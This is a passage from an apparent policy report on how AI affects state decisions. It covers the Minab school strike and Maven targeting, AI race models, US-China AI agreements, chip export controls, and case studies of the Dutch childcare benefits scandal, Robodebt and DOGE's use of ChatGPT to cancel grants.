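Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to draft options and assessments for officials than to make these decisions, and the officials also hear from advisers and allies. Simulations can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline or the name of a country, so it isn't safe to assume that a model will always be cautious. But they can't measure how often officials would follow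 bad advice or how likely a war is.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts range from 157 to at least 168.

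The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website.

The fullest account of the targeting comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whom the Los Angeles Times article quotes. They describe several failures:

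- The site's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility was years out of date. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database that planners used for targeting.
- The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming attack, which left less time to settle the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes.
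- Staff entered the school site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and this one might not have caught the error.

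If the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, this was an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft experiments could not test.

People close to the events disagree about how much AI mattered. Former military officials blamed humans and the outdated data they had supplied, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Palantir says it is not responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the work, these have caught some anomalies.

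Military Times also reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use and has not confirmed a role in this strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

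Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that humans decide what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system chose the school on its own.

These explanations are compatible. Planners without AI could have picked the same building from the same database. But Maven helped them prepare far more targets in the time they had, and anyone who trusted it to catch mistakes had less reason to look for them. A slower process would have spared the school only if somebody had checked a recent satellite image, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether anyone would have.

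The Pentagon has not published the findings of the investigation it opened in March. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been almost complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released before the 3 November elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame.

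UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Their report isn't binding, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could support later cases in international courts. A decision process that relied on AI therefore contributed, to an unknown degree, to grave harm in another country and to a legal dispute between states. The strike doesn't show that AI caused escalation, because the war had already begun and no public evidence links a later Iranian decision to the strike on the school.

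A targeting error can damage relations between states that are at peace, as happened in 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its maps and databases had the embassy in the wrong place. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts with the United States. An AI system that prepares targets faster could spread such an error further before anybody notices, or could detect it sooner.

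### Can AI prevent miscalculation?

The case for military AI starts from the mistakes people make when they lack it or ignore it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's automated combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

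The Minab strike can also be used to argue for better software. Someone in the American government had noticed the changes to the site years before the strike, but the information never reached the people who chose the targets. A system that searched both databases, or compared each target's file with recent images, could have alerted them. In a diplomatic crisis, similar tools might help officials recognise that a troop movement is an exercise or that a missile warning is false.

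Better information doesn't always calm a crisis. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that tracks a rival's missile submarines, the tracking frightens the rival because it is accurate. But if both governments can see that neither is preparing to attack, each has less reason to strike first.

The benefit of faster analysis depends on what governments do with the time it saves. Suppose officials have eight hours to respond to an ambiguous missile launch, and AI cuts the analysis from six hours to one. They now have seven hours, instead of two, to question the result and telephone the other government. If their leaders bring the deadline forward by five hours because a rival might act sooner, officials again have only two hours for these checks. Before the attack on Iran, American planners had faster software and less time, and they used the speed to prepare a very long list of targets.

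## How rivalry between states changes decisions and safeguards at home

Fear of a foreign rival can also change a government's decisions at home. If officials think another country is about to overtake theirs in AI, they may tell the army to adopt new models sooner, drop a rule that slows companies down, or restrict chip exports. They often name the rival as their reason, but that doesn't prove it was the main one. Companies that dislike a rule, and politicians who would have opposed it anyway, have good reason to mention China.

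### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. They can't be sure the steps are purely defensive, so they arm in response, which makes the first state feel less safe too. All of them can end up worse off even if none wanted a conflict. The problem is worst when weapons for attack and defence are hard to tell apart, and when attacking is easier than defending.

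AI fits the first condition well because a government can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software or to break into someone else's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead.

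Experts disagree about the second condition. AI that tracked a rival's missile submarines, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, would favour the attacker. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that US policy meant to win a race for AI far beyond human ability could provoke China into joining it. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. The argument depends on their judgement that China does not yet seem determined to race, and outsiders can't easily check Chinese intentions.

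### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how much risk competitors would accept to finish first. The model has *n* teams, which could stand for companies or states. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

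A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

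*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each wins only one race in five, so its own carelessness harms it less often. The safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk to 60%, because losing to a rival is less bad.

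Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When *µ* is 2, capability matters more and cutting corners helps less, so two bitter rivals choose complete safety if they don't know either team's capability. If each knows only its own, a weaker team takes more risk to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the second team could draw level by accepting more risk. To prevent this, the leader must keep its safety level at or below its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of at most 0.3. The table gives the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have.

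| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, than when they know more. But it can be lower when they know every team's capability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 50% if they know neither capability, 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if they know both. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, since the winner is then likely to be capable enough not to need shortcuts.

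These percentages are not estimates of real danger. In the model, each team chooses once, so it can't watch its rivals, respond to them or sign an agreement. Precautions make a disaster less likely but never help a team finish first, whereas in reality they might, because customers and armies may refuse to use unreliable AI. The safest case also requires teams not to know how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but today's developers know too much about what their systems can do for that case to be achievable. The effect of enmity is more useful for thinking about states, because reducing enmity lowers the risk in all three versions of the model.

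### Overriding state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down in their competition with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump pursued a similar aim with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on judges, Congress and how many states back down.

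Rivalry was part of the order's stated motive. The order describes a race with adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free of burdensome regulation. But it also singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and complains that some state laws could force AI to give ideologically biased answers, which has nothing to do with China. AI companies had also lobbied for a single national standard, which would save them money whatever China did. It is therefore safer to say that rivalry made the order easier to defend than that rivalry caused it, and the Senate vote shows that appeals to rivalry don't always succeed.

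Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

As a safeguard, Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

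The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

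The government said it wanted control over a supplier, and the California court found that the government was punishing a critic. Either motive could exist without a foreign rival, so the role of rivalry has to be inferred. The best evidence for it is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued in January 2026, in which he presented military AI as a race. He told staff to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He also accepted "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

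Whatever the motive, other AI suppliers have now seen that insisting on conditions can harm a supplier. Some may stop asking for them, which would be hard to observe because there would be no request on record.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race is lowering the standards for military software, and that this could make American defences easier to attack. They contrast this with the Cold War, when the engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop the first formal methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target a thousand times lower. He did this work during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not have to weaken safeguards. But his limits were for power stations, and American weapons tests during the same arms race exposed soldiers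 and people living downwind to radioactive fallout.

### Export controls on both sides

Despite American limits on chip exports, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips made by the American company Nvidia in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

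Any effect on Chinese developers is so far a forecast. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A longer gap might give Moonshot more time for testing, but might also tempt it to skip tests to catch up.

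US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the American motive openly when he said that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips they can still buy under licence because they want to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to speed up China's efforts to supply itself. If the commentators are right, the export controls will slow Chinese companies now but give the United States less influence over them later.

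The race model shows why the effect of chip controls on safety could go either way. When all competitors have full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.8 and chip controls widen the American lead from 0.4 to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.50 to about 0.63. But if the controls also raise enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.50 despite the wider lead.

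China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

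China's commerce ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It is reasonable to infer that China wanted to protect its position against the United States, but the timing alone can't prove this, since a state with no rival would also want to keep dangerous models away from criminals. Even so, the two sets of controls fit the pattern of a security dilemma, because each government describes its own controls as protection and the other has reason to see them as an attempt to hold it back.

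### From national policy to the workplace

These policies can affect employers by setting targets for AI use. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A manager whose superiors count how many departments use AI has a reason to install it before finding out which tasks it does well. Hegseth's 30-day goal creates similar pressure. If an office needs 90 days to test a new model and train its staff, it can meet the goal only by cutting the testing, the training or both.

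Subsidies make AI cheaper to adopt but leave a country with less to spend on other things. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) points out that money, engineers and grid capacity used for AI cannot be used for anything else at the same time. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In west London, some housing developers learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection, partly because of nearby data centres. These centres serve a lot of ordinary commercial demand, and rivalry between states is not the main reason for them. But a government that subsidises more of them for strategic reasons adds to the queue for grid connections.

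Faster adoption can also be good for workers. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 customer-support staff in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least experienced staff improved most, and fewer people left their jobs. The employer still decides whether to use such a gain to raise pay, serve more customers or employ fewer people. An AI subsidy does not determine that choice unless the government attaches conditions.

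Rivalry between states affects workers most directly when it weakens or delays the rules that protect them. The Colorado law that Trump criticised set duties for companies whose AI helps to decide who gets a job. If the federal government blocked such a law to compete with China, applicants whom the software wrongly rejected would lose some protection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and managing workers, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and it presented the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Such a delay may produce rules that work better, but in the meantime employers can use the software without the new duties.

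The policies are documented, and governments cite rivalry as a reason for some of them. The policies' effects on workers are mostly inferred. None of the employment studies described earlier distinguishes between AI that employers adopted because of a government's race with a rival and AI they would have adopted anyway.

### Why rivals might hold back

Rivals may still restrain themselves if they both fear the same disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster, and this omission largely determines the conclusion that both states will cut safety to the minimum. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger,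 while losing control of AI is a later one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the same competition as a trust dilemma. Each state would rather stop if the other stops, because a race could end in war or uncontrolled AI, but would rather race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each government believes about the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and examines when a pause would serve both states' interests, which depends on how much the winner would gain and how bad a loss of control would be.

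In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies to work out how high the risk of disaster must be before both would do better by slowing down. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they move only as fast as safety research allows. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so both would do better at the slower pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 2% a year.

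That is not enough to keep them at the slower pace, because each might still gain by pulling ahead alone. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when the risk is high, only restraint is.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a company that can hide its progress has time to build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of progress increased the danger, but the teams in their model chose once and could not respond to each other. The United States and China can watch each other for years and change course, so the later model is the better guide here, provided each can find out what the other has built.

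### What the United States and China have agreed

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the US and China would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). They had held the first round by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

The clearest written commitments came at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from the two governments. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind.

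Neither commitment requires anyone to slow down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said it led China by at least a year. In the race model, a large lead gives whoever is ahead room to be careful, but Trump treated the US lead as something to protect by sharing less.

Public statements do not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. They had not yet agreed to do so.

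Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

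Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and said separately that both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump did not say what the guardrails were. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

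Bessent spoke of humans being involved in "any" military decision, but also said that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second wording might allow a small strike by an autonomous drone. The difference matters because Hegseth had announced plans in September for a new command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails, because both governments have at least put it in writing. It would not give either side the regular view of the other's progress that makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if officials used it to report serious failures honestly, each government would learn more about how dangerous the technology is, and both would have a stronger reason to slow down if they found it more dangerous than they had thought.

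## Institutional cases followed link by link

Inquiries and courts can make officials hand over emails and testify under oath, which has let them trace a few cases of harmful automated decisions through many steps. In three of these cases, a public body used software to single out people or projects, and the harm spread well beyond that body. Two of them, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, largely predate today's AI. The third began in 2025, when the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models to help choose which grants and contracts to cancel.

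The lists below give the main cause of each step in brackets. "AI" means a model that learned from data, and "simpler automation" means a computer following a fixed rule. "Political choice" means a decision that ministers or officials would probably have made without the technology, though this is sometimes a matter of judgement. Most steps happen inside one government, so few of them link domains.

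### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes the main steps in the case.

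1. In 2005 a new benefits law came into force without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on new laws, had recommended one, but the cabinet wanted the benefits office to work like a machine. (Political choice)
2. Until 2011 the office's computer system was so poor that staff could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. By then a family could owe a large sum. (Simpler automation)
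3. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. Ministers ordered a crackdown. The office received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. (Political choice)
4. A risk model, which had learned from past correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to select applications for staff to check. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. (AI, of an older kind)
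5. A separate anti-fraud operation stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents who used childcare organisations under suspicion, before anybody had investigated the parents individually. (Political choice)
6. When staff found an error, they could set the allowance at zero and demand all of it back. Parents whom they accused of gross negligence couldn't get a personal repayment plan and had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments. (Political choice)

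The demand for full repayment could turn a small mistake into a crushing debt. As an invented example, suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year, the allowance covers €12,000, and the family can't show it paid €300 of its share. The missing €300 is 2% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would take back 2% of the allowance, or €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would owe €12,000, which is €500 a month for two years. If it couldn't pay, the authorities could seize its car or force the sale of its home.

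The risk model added discrimination to this harsh system. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. Staff checked the applications it selected, but this gave parents little protection because the rules left almost no room to excuse an honest mistake. The group-based stops didn't need a model. The inquiry's terms excluded risk profiles, so its findings can't show how many of the victims the model had selected.

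Parents could go to court, but for years judges upheld the demands for full repayment. The tax authority had sought such rulings to set a precedent, and people in government later cited them as a reason for not acting sooner. The inquiry concluded that the courts had been harsher than the law required. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, ended the all-or-nothing rule only in October 2019. Six years earlier, officials at the social affairs ministry had warned that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who didn't know they had broken a rule.

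The social affairs ministry set the policy and the finance ministry carried it out, so responsibility was split. When the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, the responsible minister thought it was an isolated case. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). The political effect was limited, since his party won the most seats in the election that March and he led the next government too.

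A second inquiry, which reported in 2024, found that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced the help available to people who struggled with the forms (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). The loss of help probably led to more of the mistakes that the authorities then punished. This resembles the link from work to organisational decisions, except that budget cuts, not AI, weakened the service. In 2024, one couple were still fighting to get their children back from a foster home (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

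### Robodebt

Robodebt's central calculation, called income averaging, needed only division and subtraction. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the period under review. It then compared the average for each fortnight with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

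Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system would treat the person as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If that income would have reduced each payment by A$200, the person would appear to owe A$2,600 for 13 correct payments.

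Averaging income works only for people with steady earnings, and the court pointed out that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or occasional work. Insecure work therefore exposed people to false debts, although AI played no part in the insecure work or the debts. The scheme developed in five steps.

1. Officials proposed the scheme to recover money, and the cabinet approved it as a budget measure in 2015. (Political choice)
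2. A computer averaged people's incomes and flagged possible overpayments. (Simpler automation)
3. Staff no longer had to investigate each mismatch before the department raised a debt. The person had to explain the difference, sometimes with records that were several years old, and owed the money if the explanation was missing or insufficient. (Political choice, which simpler automation made possible on a large scale)
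4. The department took repayments out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. (Political choice)
5. Ministers and officials kept the scheme going despite adverse rulings and legal advice. (Political choice)

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

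The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department went on using it against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended one system for bringing important rulings to senior officials' attention and another for publishing them. Without these systems, officials could keep using a method even after hundreds of people had separately won appeals against it on the same argument.

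Some officials also hid the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that a second official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

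In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later uncovered more evidence. Beach (2026) approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and wrote that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. The scheme ran until November 2019, when victims began a class action and the government conceded a separate test case.

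The royal commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that the commissioner was confident there had been other such tragedies.

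The scheme was part of a package of measures meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts its cost to government agencies at A$971 million, and the government also had to refund what it had collected. About 125,000 registered claimants will share a further A$475 million, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is an average of A$3,800 each before deductions. Despite the public attention to Robodebt, Australia's more recent tool for setting aged-care funding also left human assessors unable to correct it.

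### Language models and the DOGE cuts

President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to cut government spending, and Elon Musk ran it at first. The best evidence of how DOGE used AI comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court ruling about an agency that funds historical research, museums and other work in the humanities.

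1. Executive orders in early 2025 told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to review all their grants within 30 days. (Political choice)
2. The agency's staff rated its recent grants by their connection with DEI. A DOGE employee separately searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot". (Political choice, with simpler automation)
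3. The employee then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that staff had not connected with DEI, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The employee did not define the term or know how ChatGPT understood it. (AI)
4. DOGE combined the results into lists of grants to cancel. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked it to spare some of them, but two DOGE employees rejected the request. (Political choice)
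5. In the first three days of April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and put McDonald's name on the notices. (Political choice)

ChatGPT seems to have reacted to stray words in the descriptions. It classed a museum pavilion with a whale skeleton as DEI because the plan promised an "inclusive" experience. It did the same with an edition of ancient Roman laws and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The two DOGE employees hadn't read the grant applications, and the government could not name any case in which they had examined ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. They had therefore delegated much of the analysis to ChatGPT, although people still sent the notices.

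On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled that cancelling the humanities grants violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to do it, according to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

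AI probably affected the stated reasons for the cuts more than their number. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, mostly archives such as George Washington's papers, so the method of selection could make little difference. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". But ChatGPT could supply a short written reason for every grant, and DOGE went from its first meeting with the agency's leaders to the notices in three weeks. The two employees had no experience of reviewing humanities projects and would have needed much longer to write so many reasons themselves.

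The cuts also harmed people's work. Several scholars said in their lawsuits that their grants had required them to take leave from teaching, so the cuts left them without income they had counted on. This is an observed link from organisational decisions to work, though the main cause was a political choice.

DOGE also used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica obtained the code, the first version of which the engineer Sahil Lavingia finished on the second day of the job. The code sent a language model about the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

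It is hard to tell how much this tool changed. A later ProPublica article reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts. ProPublica's first investigation had matched at least two dozen cancellations to the tool's list, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA says its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia says staff corrected the errors in contract values. But a political choice had made staff review a weak check even before Lavingia wrote the tool. Staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters.

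The contract cuts and staff cuts could have compounded each other. The tool's instructions favoured ending contracts for work that the VA could do itself, while the Trump administration aimed to remove about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs. Employees who have left can't take over a contractor's work. In July 2025 the VA dropped its plan for mass dismissals and said it expected to lose nearly 30,000 staff by the end of September, mainly through resignations, retirements and a hiring freeze. Across the federal government, the personnel office expected about 300,000 fewer civilian employees by the end of 2025, mostly through voluntary departures. These reductions came from political decisions about the size of government, which did not depend on AI.

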